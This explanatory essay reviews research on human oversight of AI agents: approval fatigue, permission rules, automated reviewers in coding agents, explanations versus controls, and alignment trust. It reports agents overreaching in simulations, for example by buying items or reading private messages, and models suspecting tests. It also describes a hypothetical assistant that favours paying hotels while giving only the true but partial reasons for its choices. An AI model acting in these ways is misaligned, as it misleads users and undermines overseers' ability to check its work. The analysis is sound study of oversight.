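Undoing an agent's action helps only if the user notices the mistake in time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although they found far more defects in some tasks than in others. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*,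 and some of them treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Checking an agent's work can therefore give people confidence that does not match how reliable the work is.

### When editing plans and correcting steps helps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two of these controls with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones. It wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table shows how often the agent completed each task correctly.

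| Task | Original plan | No control | Correct actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Return flights | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
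| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Control helped when people could use it at the stage where the error occurred. The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, so the agent made only one of them unless someone split the step. The plan for Japan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and only people who could correct its actions could fix this. The alarm plan was also sound, and people who edited it often made it worse. Control significantly changed how often the agent succeeded in only these three tasks.

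He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later its execution, to give a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted good work or distrusted bad work. About half of the judgements of plans were calibrated in every group, as were about 65 per cent of the judgements of execution. Neither control significantly improved calibration overall, and people who could edit the alarm plan judged it less well than those who could not. Among people who could not edit plans, between 79 and 97 per cent trusted each of the three flawed ones. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look right.

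The measure for plans has a weakness because the researchers asked participants whether they expected a correct outcome, but compared their answers with the quality of the plan. The credit card plan counted as flawed, yet the agent succeeded 78 per cent of the time without help, so people who trusted the plan were usually right about the outcome. The Japan plan counted as sound, but people who trusted it without being able to correct the agent's actions were usually wrong. The measure for execution is better evidence because it used the actual outcome, and it also showed no benefit from control.

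Participants with more control found the work more demanding and were less confident in the stage they controlled. Lower confidence might have been appropriate, since the agent failed about half the time, but it did not help participants tell the agent's successes from its failures.

Current agents make fewer planning mistakes than earlier ones and do not need a separate step for every action. As plans improve, users have fewer errors to correct, and their edits are more likely to make a good plan worse. But editing remains useful however capable the agent is, because a sound plan can still differ from what the user wants.

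### Rules made in advance

Standing permissions seem to offer protection with less effort, because one decision covers many actions. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and personal data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

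One group of participants approved or refused every action. In another, an AI reviewer let some actions run and asked the participant about the rest, including all seven that overreached. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
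|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Questions during the day | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who made their own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. The difference from the group asked to approve each action remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the group with an AI reviewer did not. The rule-makers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent wanted to act. They then approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions the agent asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group asked to approve each action.

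Cautious people who chose "never" were not asked, which could explain part of this gap but not all of it. For the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 people were asked and 19 approved. Even if the other four had all refused, 54 per cent of the group would have approved, compared with 32 per cent of those who were asked to approve every action. Yan's data cannot show why. People may have felt that their rules already protected them, or may have been less careful because the money was imaginary.

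Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable differences between groups. Like the placebo sliders, the rules show that people can feel in control without getting the protection they expect. Unlike the sliders, the rules did work, but only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", which would have blocked every attempt to read private data without blocking anything the task required.

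### What developers report about everyday use

Companies can see how people supervise agents outside the laboratory. In 2026, Anthropic published several sets of figures about its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approved 93 per cent of permission requests according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented. They evidently do not approve everything by reflex, but this does not show that they read plans more carefully than permission requests, because a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

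Supervision also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

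Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a change in how they oversee agents, from approving individual actions to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the rise is weak evidence of vigilance. Users who review every action before it runs can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. People also interrupt for other reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input.

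### How much protection a glance provides

Habituation is a weakening response to something that recurs. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to security warnings they had seen repeatedly. Automation complacency is an older idea from the study of pilots and plant operators, who sometimes monitored a machine less closely because it had been reliable. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, the cruise ship that ran aground, are a classic case. An agent that asks often and is usually right can produce both, because habituation depends on how many requests a person has seen and complacency on how well the machine has performed.

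Users with the same high approval rate can provide different amounts of protection. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, five of them harmful, and the user approves 95 after a glance and refuses the other five. She could stop all five harmful requests or none, depending on which ones she refuses.

| How well her glance identifies harm | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
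| Not at all, so she refuses at random | 0.25 of 5 on average | 4.75 |
| She spots 17 per cent of harmful requests | 0.85 of 5 on average | 4.15 |
| She spots half of them | 2.5 of 5 on average | 2.5 |
| She spots all of them | 5 of 5 | 0 |

If she refuses at random, there is a 77 per cent chance that all five harmful requests will go ahead.

In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. They refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. At the 5 per cent rate, the user in the example would stop an average of 0.25 out of five harmful requests, the same as if she refused at random.

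The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers may be more careful with code they care about. Harmful requests are also probably much rarer in ordinary use than in the example. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all requests. At 30 seconds per request, she would need more than eight hours to stop one harmful request. Skimming may therefore be sensible for ordinary commands, but it can leave a user exposed to a rare one that destroys something important.

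### Earned trust or fading vigilance

Users may check an agent less often because experience has given them good reason to trust it. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8 per cent of respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. Many also varied their checks with the risk, with 76.6 per cent saying they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or gain extra system privileges. If the agent's record causes people to check less, their trust is warranted under Jacovi and colleagues' definition.

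People may instead have stopped paying attention. Of those who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after many similar requests, and another often approved them without much thought because of deadlines. In such cases, people rely on the agent more but may not trust it more. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a sign that the user wants the same answer in future.

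Both can be true of the same person, and counting checks will not separate them. The following comparisons could.

| What researchers could compare | If trust is earned | If vigilance is fading |
|---|---|---|
| Users who have seen equally many requests from good and bad agents | Checks fall only with the good agent | Checks fall with both |
| Minor and serious actions | Checks fall mainly for minor actions | Checks fall for both |
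| The same agent before and after it gets worse | Checks rise again | Checks stay low |
| The end of one session and the start of the next | Checks stay about the same | Checks rise after the rest |
| Early and late responses to planted dangerous requests | Users keep stopping them | Users stop fewer of them |

Comparing what people do before and after an agent gets worse is a version of Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust. It measures behavior, so researchers would also have to ask users how much they trust the agent.

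Fading vigilance better explains the results from Anthropic's testers, because even a trusting person who read a clearly dangerous command should have stopped it. The results do not rule out the other explanation, since 50 harmless requests are some evidence that the next one will be harmless. The survey answers point towards more selective checking, but people may overestimate their own care, and the 1993 experiment on complacency suggests that people's stated attitudes can be a poor guide to their vigilance.

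A better study would insert harmless copies of dangerous requests into the ordinary work of consenting participants, at random times and with agents of different quality. The results would matter for law as well as product design. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to override AI systems in high-risk uses, but this power doesn't protect anyone if the overseer has stopped checking what the system does.

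### Asking less often

Companies have reduced the number of approval requests rather than trying to make users read every one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how frequent requests made users of OpenAI's Codex less safe. Some switched to a mode with no restrictions, some wrote rules broad enough to allow almost any command, and others approved actions they did not understand. OpenAI now offers a mode in which a second AI agent reviews actions that go beyond preset limits. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in this mode. In OpenAI's illustration, a user who would once have been asked to approve 720 of 10,000 actions is now asked about three.

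Anthropic made a similar change. It introduced automated review as an option in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default in August for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions. In the test with paid testers, people blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. However, inattentive testers are easy to outperform, and both companies benefit when customers let agents work for longer. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic said the reviewer had missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. It conceded that automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

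Fewer requests could help users give each one proper attention. At 30 seconds each, 720 requests would take six hours to read, while three would take a minute and a half. But the user then relies on the reviewer as well as the agent, and she sees less of what either does. If the reviewer misses something, she may take the small number of requests as a sign that nothing went wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9 per cent wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, which would give them some evidence for judging the agent. However, many said they skipped parts of the agent's displayed reasoning because they lacked time or had too much to read.

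Designers could instead reserve interruptions for actions that are hard to reverse. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a permission request should state whether and how the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings if she cannot. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, Claude classified only 0.8 per cent as irreversible. If that estimate is roughly right, users could check most of the irreversible actions without returning to constant approvals. They would still have to check the other actions in time to undo any mistakes, because even a reversible mistake can do lasting harm if nobody notices it.

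## Explanation and control tested side by side

A heatmap in a factory and an adjustable forecast of test scores are hard to compare because the tasks, systems and people all differ. A few research teams have compared explanations and controls on the same system. Their experiments also test the last premise of the argument for control, that using a control teaches people how good the system is.

### Judging a route planner

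In *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2022) studied optimisation software, which searches for the best solution to a problem with a measurable goal. In their example, a company sends electricians to customers. Each customer needs a visit of a certain length within a certain period, and each electrician starts and ends the day at a depot. The program assigns customers to electricians and orders the visits to minimise the total distance travelled.

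Few users can follow how a planning program works, and users cannot tell from a single plan whether a better one exists, but anyone can tell which of two plans is shorter.

The researchers computed all the plans in advance. The *good* program showed the shortest plans a solver could find within 30 minutes, the *medium* program showed plans 15 per cent worse, and the *poor* program showed plans 30 per cent worse. Because they could vary plan quality without changing the interface, they could run something close to Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust.

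### Watching the program work

In the first experiment, 28 people judged the good and the poor program, each with and without an explanation of its progress. The explanation was an animation of the intermediate plans, with a line chart of the total distance. Lee and See had recommended this kind of display in their 2004 review. Half the participants counted as experts, because they knew something about optimisation or had come across routing problems before. All participants rated four plans from each program and then how much they trusted that program, on a scale from 1 to 7.

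Explanations significantly raised trust in the poor program (p = 0.0002) but not in the good one (p = 0.885), which participants already rated highly. The number of participants who trusted the poor program more than the good one rose from 5 of 28 without explanations to 13 with them, and 6 of those 13 were experts. Participants also felt they understood both programs better with explanations.

The chart was accurate, but it could not show which program was better. The solver reported a new plan only when it was shorter than the best so far, so the line fell for both programs and could never rise. Liu and colleagues had also rescaled the charts to give the lines similar slopes, because people in pilot tests were quick to judge a program by its slope. The rescaling removed a misleading cue, since a steep fall may mean only that the first plan was very long, but it also made the good and poor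 programs look alike.

A falling line on a chart shows how much a plan has improved, but not how far it still is from the best possible plan, which the user needs to know. If the best possible plan is 100 kilometres long, a program that shortens its plan from 200 kilometres to 130 has cut the distance by 35 per cent, but the plan is still 30 per cent too long. One participant found the chart convincing because it was "clearly dropping down". Marking the best possible length on the chart would show the remaining gap, but for a hard problem nobody may know that length.

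### Trying to beat the program

The second experiment had 30 participants, who judged six plans from each of the three programs. Ten could only inspect the plans. Another ten could drag a customer to a different time or electrician and immediately see the new total distance. The last ten could also press a button that found the best order for one electrician's visits. Each group had five experts and five non-experts.

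| | Inspect only | Drag customers | Drag and use the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the good program more than the medium one | Not significantly (p = 0.639) | Yes (p = 0.018) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Plans improved, good program | – | None | One case in the whole group |
| Plans improved, medium program | – | 2.4 of 6 on average | 3 of 6 |
| Plans improved, poor program | – | 3.6 of 6 on average | 5 of 6 |

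People with the button trusted the good program more (p = 0.040) and the medium program less (p = 0.048) than people who could only inspect the plans. Nobody with the button trusted the medium program more than the good one, while five of the ten who could only inspect did. Trust in the poor program did not differ significantly between the groups, probably because its plans were so bad that most people noticed without help.

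This is modest evidence, since each group had ten people and two results were only just below 0.05. The evidence for dragging alone is weaker still, because that group's trust in each program did not differ significantly from that of the people who only inspected. But the direction of the changes is encouraging. Trust rose for the good program and fell for the medium one, whereas it should have risen for both if people had simply enjoyed having a control. The programs' quality was therefore affecting trust, as warranted trust requires.

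Participants described how this worked. They tried to improve a plan, and when they could not, they thought better of the program. Bayes' rule shows why this is sound reasoning. If a user is unsure whether a program is good or medium, then

odds that it is good, after an observation = odds before × (chance of the observation with a good program ÷ chance of it with a medium one)

Suppose she starts at even odds. In the group with the button, people improved the good program's plans in about one of 60 attempts (ten people with six plans each) and the medium program's plans in half of attempts. If those rates apply to her and each attempt is independent, her belief should change as follows.

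| What she observes | Chance with the good program | Chance with the medium program | Belief that the program is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line on the chart falls | 100% | 100% | 50%, as before |
| She fails to improve one plan | 98.3% | 50% | 66% |
| She fails to improve three plans | 95.1% | 12.5% | 88% |
| She improves the first plan she tries | 1.7% | 50% | 3% |

The falling line should not change her belief, because she would see it in either case. Her own attempts are informative because their results differ from program to program.

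This supports the last premise of the argument for control, but only under certain conditions. The user has to make a serious attempt, since someone who gives up after one move will fail to improve any plan and may conclude that every program is good. The lesson also takes time, as non-experts spent significantly longer on the plans when they could change them. Most importantly, the user needs to see immediately whether a change helped. People who adjusted forecasts of test scores or edited an AI agent's plans had no such feedback, which may be why editing plans did not improve calibration.

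Liu and colleagues expect their method to work less well for machine learning, where users often can't compare the quality of two outputs, and for problems with several conflicting goals. Their participants also lost nothing by trusting a bad plan. They tested the explanation and the control in separate experiments with different designs, so their results cannot show how much better one is than the other, or what happens when people have both.

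### Explanations with and without a way to respond

In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues ran two experiments that varied both explanation and control. They asked 180 people in each experiment to imagine sorting their boss's email with a program that labelled each message as about hockey or baseball. The program was right 76.5 per cent of the time on test data in the first experiment, after learning from 16 emails, and 94.4 per cent of the time in the second, after learning from 200.

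Every participant reviewed 20 labelled emails. Half saw an explanation, which highlighted the three words that had most influenced the label. A third of all participants could only review the labels, a third also confirmed or corrected each one, and a third suggested three words that the program should use. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the program would learn from it after the last email. The program never did so during the experiment, but participants could not tell because they saw no more labels.

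Afterwards, participants rated whether they would trust the program to sort the emails correctly. The table shows the share who agreed and how much trust differed between the weak and the strong program.

| What participants could do | No explanation: weak program | No explanation: strong program | Difference | Explanation: weak program | Explanation: strong program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
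| Review only | 57% | 90% | 33 points | 30% | 73% | 43 points |
| Confirm or correct labels | 73% | 70% | −3 points | 38% | 77% | 39 points |
| Suggest words | 77% | 63% | −14 points | 45% | 83% | 38 points |

With the weak program, explanations lowered trust (p < 0.001) and giving feedback raised it (p = 0.015). With the strong program, neither had a clear effect alone, but the combination mattered (p = 0.004). People who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted the strong program less than people who had neither.

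Smith-Renner and colleagues analysed the two programs separately and did not test the differences between them. With about 30 people in each group, any one of those differences could easily be 20 points too high or too low. Even so, trust was about 40 points higher for the better program among people who saw explanations, whatever feedback they gave, but no higher among those who gave feedback without seeing explanations.

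The explanations probably helped because participants could check them. Anyone who knows a little about sport can see whether a highlighted word relates to hockey. A program that has learned from 16 emails will often rely on words that appeared in them by chance, and the highlighting made this visible. One participant complained that the program often had not picked out the best words.

The effect of feedback is harder to judge. Participants were thinking about future use of the program, and they expected it to have learned from their feedback by then. When the researchers later applied the feedback, suggested words raised the weak program's accuracy to 86.2 per cent and corrected labels raised it to 83.6 per cent. The strong program improved by at most 1.4 percentage points. More trust in the weak program would have been reasonable if it had been updated as promised. But it would still have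 been about ten points less accurate than the strong one, and the trust of participants who saw no explanations did not reflect that difference.

Some participants expected the program to improve even though they had no reason to. Of the 60 people who reviewed the weak program's labels without giving feedback, 47 per cent thought it would do better on new emails, and 53 per cent predicted that it would now correctly label an email it had earlier got wrong. A participant in the other experiment wrote that such programs get better the more they do a task. A company that does not say whether its product learns from use may benefit from this belief without making a false claim.

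These results seem to conflict with those of Honeycutt and colleagues, who found that correcting boxes around faces lowered people's trust in the system. Honeycutt's participants later saw the supposedly updated system make more mistakes, whereas nobody in the email experiments saw an update that could disappoint them. But disappointment cannot fully explain the loss of trust, because correcting boxes lowered it even when the system's accuracy rose. The work of redrawing the boxes may also have reduced trust.

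Pleasing users may conflict with calibrating their trust. With the weak program, 73 per cent of those who saw explanations but could not respond said they would find it frustrating to use, compared with 23 per cent of those who suggested words without seeing explanations. Yet the first group's low trust in the weak program, relative to the strong one, was closer to what the program's quality warranted. A designer who chose between the two interfaces by user preference would choose the one that hid the program's faults.

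### When people accept a poor assistant

The same conflict appears in work on a deliberately unreliable product. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built a mock email program that highlighted meeting requests and offered to add them to the user's calendar. It classified half of the emails correctly, whereas people in early tests expected it to get about 75 per cent right. In 20 emails, one version raised eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the other raised two false alarms and missed eight requests.

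Before using the program, some people saw a gauge showing its accuracy as 50 per cent. Others saw an explanation made up of four example sentences with the program's result for each. A third group got a slider for adjusting its sensitivity, labelled "Fewer detections" at one end and "More detections" at the other. In a first study of 116 participants with usable data, the gauge lowered expectations of accuracy, the explanation increased people's sense of understanding and the slider increased their sense of control.

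In a second study, people used the assistant to handle 20 emails, and Kocielnik and colleagues measured acceptance, an average of ratings such as whether people would use the assistant and whether they found it helpful. With the version that missed requests, acceptance fell by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale among people who had seen none of the devices, but by only 0.17 among those who had used the slider. This difference was significant. The gauge had a weaker effect, and the explanation's effect was not significant. With the version that raised false alarms, none of the three made a significant difference.

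This evidence is too weak to conclude that control works better than explanation. The groups had between 16 and 24 people each, and the three devices did not differ significantly. Some participants received both an explanation and a slider, but the researchers left all the combined groups out of this analysis because their acceptance already differed before they saw anything.

The slider was also probably a placebo, like the settings in the hiring experiment by Zysk and colleagues, which did not change the recommendations. Each person was randomly assigned one version of the assistant, and the design implies that the slider did not change which version they used. If so, the slider helped preserve people's acceptance of an assistant that missed 8 of 13 meeting requests, without improving its performance.

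A working slider could have helped users. People rated the version with false alarms as 13 points more accurate than the one with missed requests, although both were right equally often, and they were more willing to use it. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest this is because a wrong highlight is easy to ignore, while a missed request means reading carefully and making the calendar entry by hand. Someone who could choose between the two kinds of error would get a more useful assistant with the same accuracy and have a good reason to accept it.

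*Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (Westphal, Vössing and colleagues, 2023) also reports better results with control. Its three experiments let people adjust a system's recommendations and gave them explanations of the system's reasoning. Control increased trust, people's sense of understanding and their compliance with the recommendations. Explanations helped people retrace the system's reasoning but also made the task more complex, so their effect depended on how well a person could cope with complex tasks. For some users, explanations could reduce trust and compliance.

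The study is based on cognitive load theory, which holds that people can handle only a limited amount of information at once. On this view, an explanation competes for attention with the task it is meant to support. Adding one may make the user more likely to spot an error, but it may also increase the effort of looking for it, and that added effort can outweigh the benefit.

Higher compliance is an improvement only if the recommendations are better than the decisions people would have made alone. The increase in understanding is also hard to interpret. People may learn how a system behaves by changing its output and seeing what happens, as the users of the route planner did, or they may just feel more familiar with a system they have adjusted. Asking them to predict the system's next output would help distinguish learning from familiarity.

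### What each needs from the other

Users may be unable to correct a fault that an explanation reveals, and they may not know how to use a control they are given. In an invented example, a program makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of them wrong. With explanations, a user can identify ten of the wrong ones and never mistakes a right one for a wrong one. Without explanations, she knows that about 20 are wrong but not which ones, so she reverses 20 at random if the program lets her.

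| | She cannot change the recommendations | She can change them |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 errors | 32 errors on average |
| Explanation | 20 errors, ten of which she knows about | 10 errors |

Reversing 20 at random corrects four wrong recommendations on average and spoils 16 right ones. She would have done better without the control.

The explanation alone prevents no errors, but it may still calibrate the user's trust, because she has learned that the program makes mistakes and what kind they are. Whether this helps her depends on her position. A loan officer who isn't allowed to change a recommendation can perhaps refuse to act on it, which is a form of control. A rejected applicant has no such choice, so an explanation is much more useful to her if she can also contest the decision.

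Users can make informed use of a control without explanations if they have knowledge of their own. In the email experiments, the words people suggested improved the program by almost the same amount whether or not they had seen its explanations. Participants classified 91 per cent of the emails correctly themselves, so they could supply good reasons without seeing the program's. By contrast, the participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, who knew only the facts that the model had already used, made its forecasts slightly worse. Explanations should therefore add most to a control when users can recognise a bad reason but could not have found the error without help.

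Some designs combine explanation and control in a single feature. Smith-Renner and colleagues describe EluciDebug, Kulesza and colleagues' 2015 program that sorted messages into two classes and showed which words had counted towards each result. Users could then tell it which words ought to count. They understood the program and corrected its mistakes better than people using a version without explanations or word-level feedback. The list of words explained what the program relied on and also let users change how it worked. Dragging a customer to another electrician also does both, because it gives the company a plan it could use and a new distance that reveals something about the quality of the original. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may serve as a kind of local explanation.

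Many interactive explanations let users ask questions or try different inputs without giving them power over the result. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) compared one such explanation with other kinds in a loan approval game. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with a list of important factors, 3.87 with more context and 4.22 when people could query the program. Only 15 people took part, about four in each condition, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The averages also combine results for two programs, one about 90 per cent accurate and the other about 65 per cent. Participants were more accepting of the less accurate program if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. This may be a warning, because questioning a system helps people calibrate their trust only if bad answers lower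 it.

A user of a language model can test what influences its advice without a special interface. Suppose she tells a chatbot she would like to buy a house, and it recommends buying and gives financial reasons. She can then start a new conversation, give the same finances, and say she would like to keep renting. She would have to repeat both versions several times, because language models often answer the same question differently. If the chatbot recommends buying in nine out of ten conversations where she prefers to buy and two out of ten where she prefers to rent, her stated preference strongly influenced the advice, even if the chatbot gave only financial reasons.

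Researchers use this method when they plant a hint in a question, and it does not depend on the model's own account of its reasoning. But few people will hold 20 conversations to test one piece of advice, so most would benefit only if the software ran the comparison for them and showed the result.

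## What neither an explanation nor a control can show

A user who tells a chatbot she wants to buy a house can test whether that slants its advice by changing what she typed. She could not use this test to detect the influence of a mortgage lender that had paid the chatbot's developer. The chatbot could give reasons for its advice and let her reject it without ever revealing the payment.

### Trust in competence and trust in alignment

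Manzini and colleagues argue that people who use an AI assistant place two kinds of trust in both the assistant and its developer. *Competence trust* is the belief that the assistant or developer has the skills to do what it is supposed to do. *Alignment trust* is the belief that its aims and interests fit the user's. The table applies these distinctions to an agent that books business trips.

| | Competence | Alignment |
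|---|---|---|
| The agent | It can find and book a suitable train | It looks for the train that suits the traveller best |
| The developer | It can build and test such an agent | It wants the agent to serve travellers, even if something else would earn more |

Most experiments on explanation and control concern the system's competence. The system forecasts a test score or reads an X-ray, and its answer can be right or wrong, but no company profits when a participant accepts a bad answer. Manzini and colleagues similarly complain that experiments tend to study the technology in isolation from the people who develop it.

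Alignment trust can arise for poor reasons. An assistant's friendly manner or its role may make it seem to share the user's interests. For example, a person who asks for medical advice may expect the assistant to be as committed to her health as a doctor is required to be, although the assistant has no such professional duty.

Competence and alignment are not always easy to distinguish. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that gives convincing but unsafe advice because it was trained on an internet forum where non-experts discuss their health. They call this accidental misalignment, but one could equally call it incompetence. The distinction is clearest when an assistant works exactly as its developer intends, but the developer's intentions conflict with the user's.

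### How a biased booking passes every check

Manzini and colleagues describe a case in which a user thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for privileged access.

Suppose this assistant explains every booking and lets her change it. She needs a hotel in Vienna, and five meet her requirements about equally well, but one of them has paid the developer.

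1. The assistant chooses the hotel that paid.
2. It explains that the room is within her budget, close to the conference and well reviewed. All of this is true, and all of it mattered, because the assistant would have passed over a hotel that was too expensive or too far away.
3. She checks the price, the map and the reviews, and finds no mistake.
4. She looks at the other four hotels. None is clearly better, so she leaves the booking as it is.
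5. She enjoys her stay and trusts the assistant more.

The explanation leaves out the payment, and she cannot discover this by checking the reasons it gives. The control works too, but she has no reason to use it.

More experience would help her very little. Suppose she makes ten similar trips, each with five suitable hotels, one of which has paid. A neutral assistant would choose the paying hotel 20 per cent of the time, and a slightly biased one 30 per cent. Even if she knew which hotels had paid, finding three or more of them in her ten bookings would be weak evidence of bias, because this would happen 32 per cent of the time with the neutral assistant and 62 per cent with the biased one. An auditor with a list of payments and 1,000 bookings would expect about 200 paying hotels from the neutral assistant and 300 from the biased one. Chance would rarely move either figure by more than 30,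 so the auditor could easily tell the two assistants apart.

The harm to each traveller may also be too small to notice. If the bias diverts one booking in ten and each diverted booking leaves her 10 euros worse off, she loses an average of one euro per booking. Over a million bookings, travellers lose a million euros.

A designer could label every hotel that has paid and add a switch to exclude those hotels. This would improve both the explanation and the control, and a law could require it. But a user cannot tell whether the switch excludes all the paying hotels or only some of them. If the bias came from training, a language model might also leave it out of the reasons it gives, as models often do with other influences. An interface can display the information the user needs, but someone with access to the developer's records has to confirm that it is true.

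### Evidence at three levels

Manzini and colleagues therefore want users to have evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's organisational practices, and third-party governance. All six worked for Google, which develops such assistants, so they were not arguing from hostility to the industry.

On *design*, they ask developers to research how to keep assistants safe and aligned, test them throughout development and monitor them after release. They also want studies of how particular features affect users. For example, a friendly manner might be appropriate in a mathematics tutor if it encourages children to work without misleading them about what the tutor can do.

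They give three reasons why good design is not enough. First, large models can behave in ways their developers did not predict and discover only when the models receive new kinds of input. Second, developers can't foresee every situation in which people will use an assistant, including those where it interacts with other assistants. Two assistants may compete for the same concert tickets, for example, or have to agree on a restaurant for users with different tastes. Third, an assistant collects intimate knowledge of its user, and the product's design does not determine how the company will later use that knowledge.

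Tests of a finished design have also become harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models often suspect they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Evidence about the *organisation* includes published principles, internal review bodies, testing teams independent of the people who build the product, and procedures for reporting problems after release. Manzini and colleagues favour claims precise enough for someone to prove false. "Payments from hotels do not affect their ranking" is such a claim, but "we put travellers first" is too vague to disprove.

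But a company that publishes such claims still has commercial interests, and may have legitimate reasons to keep some of the evidence secret. Manzini and colleagues note that tobacco companies misled customers about the risks of smoking, and that Volkswagen betrayed its customers' trust over emissions. The AI industry also lacks established standards for judging a company's internal procedures. A developer can improve its reputation as soon as it signs a commitment, and often faces few consequences for breaking it later.

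*Third-party governance* covers laws, regulators, standards bodies and outside auditors. They can check a company's claims, hold it to account and give users a way to seek compensation. Responsibility can still be hard to assign, for example when one company trains a model and another turns it into a travel assistant, because the first may not foresee how the second will use the model and the second may be unable to inspect it.

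The three-level account identifies where evidence should come from, but Manzini and colleagues leave open how much is enough. They describe documentation as a signal of trustworthiness rather than full proof. They called their analysis speculative in 2024, before the kind of assistant they had in mind was widely used. Their hotel example involves little speculation, however, because it only requires a developer that has something to sell besides the assistant.

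### Why more trust is the wrong aim

In her 2013 talk *What We Don't Understand About Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should aim for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, rather than simply more trust. Companies and public bodies cannot rebuild trust by themselves, because other people decide whether to give it. But they can be trustworthy and provide evidence of it that people can use.

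O'Neill's example of such evidence is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them a reason to trust it. On this view, a promise to refund every bad booking is better evidence than a cancellation button, because it gives the developer a financial reason to make fewer bad bookings. The button only lets a traveller escape a bad booking if she notices it in time. But even a refund would not expose the bias towards paying hotels, since a guest who enjoyed her stay will not ask for her money back.

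Much disclosure also fails to meet O'Neill's condition that people must be able to use the evidence. A traveller may be unable to judge any of the evidence in a 200-page safety report, even if it contains everything an expert needs.

One reply to O'Neill is that too little trust also does harm. Manzini and colleagues point out that people who refuse to use a good assistant may miss out on education, advice or easier access to health care and government benefits. Distrust may be most common among older people and communities that earlier technologies have disadvantaged, so it could widen existing inequalities.

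This is a good reason to care about under-trust, but it doesn't conflict with O'Neill's aim, which includes more trust where it is deserved. The disagreement is about the remedy. If a community distrusts an assistant because past technologies treated its members badly, a warmer voice or a reassuring slider might persuade them to use it, but would do the same for a bad assistant. Evidence that the assistant works for people like them would address the reason for their distrust. It may persuade fewer of them, and more slowly, which is a drawback if the assistant is good.

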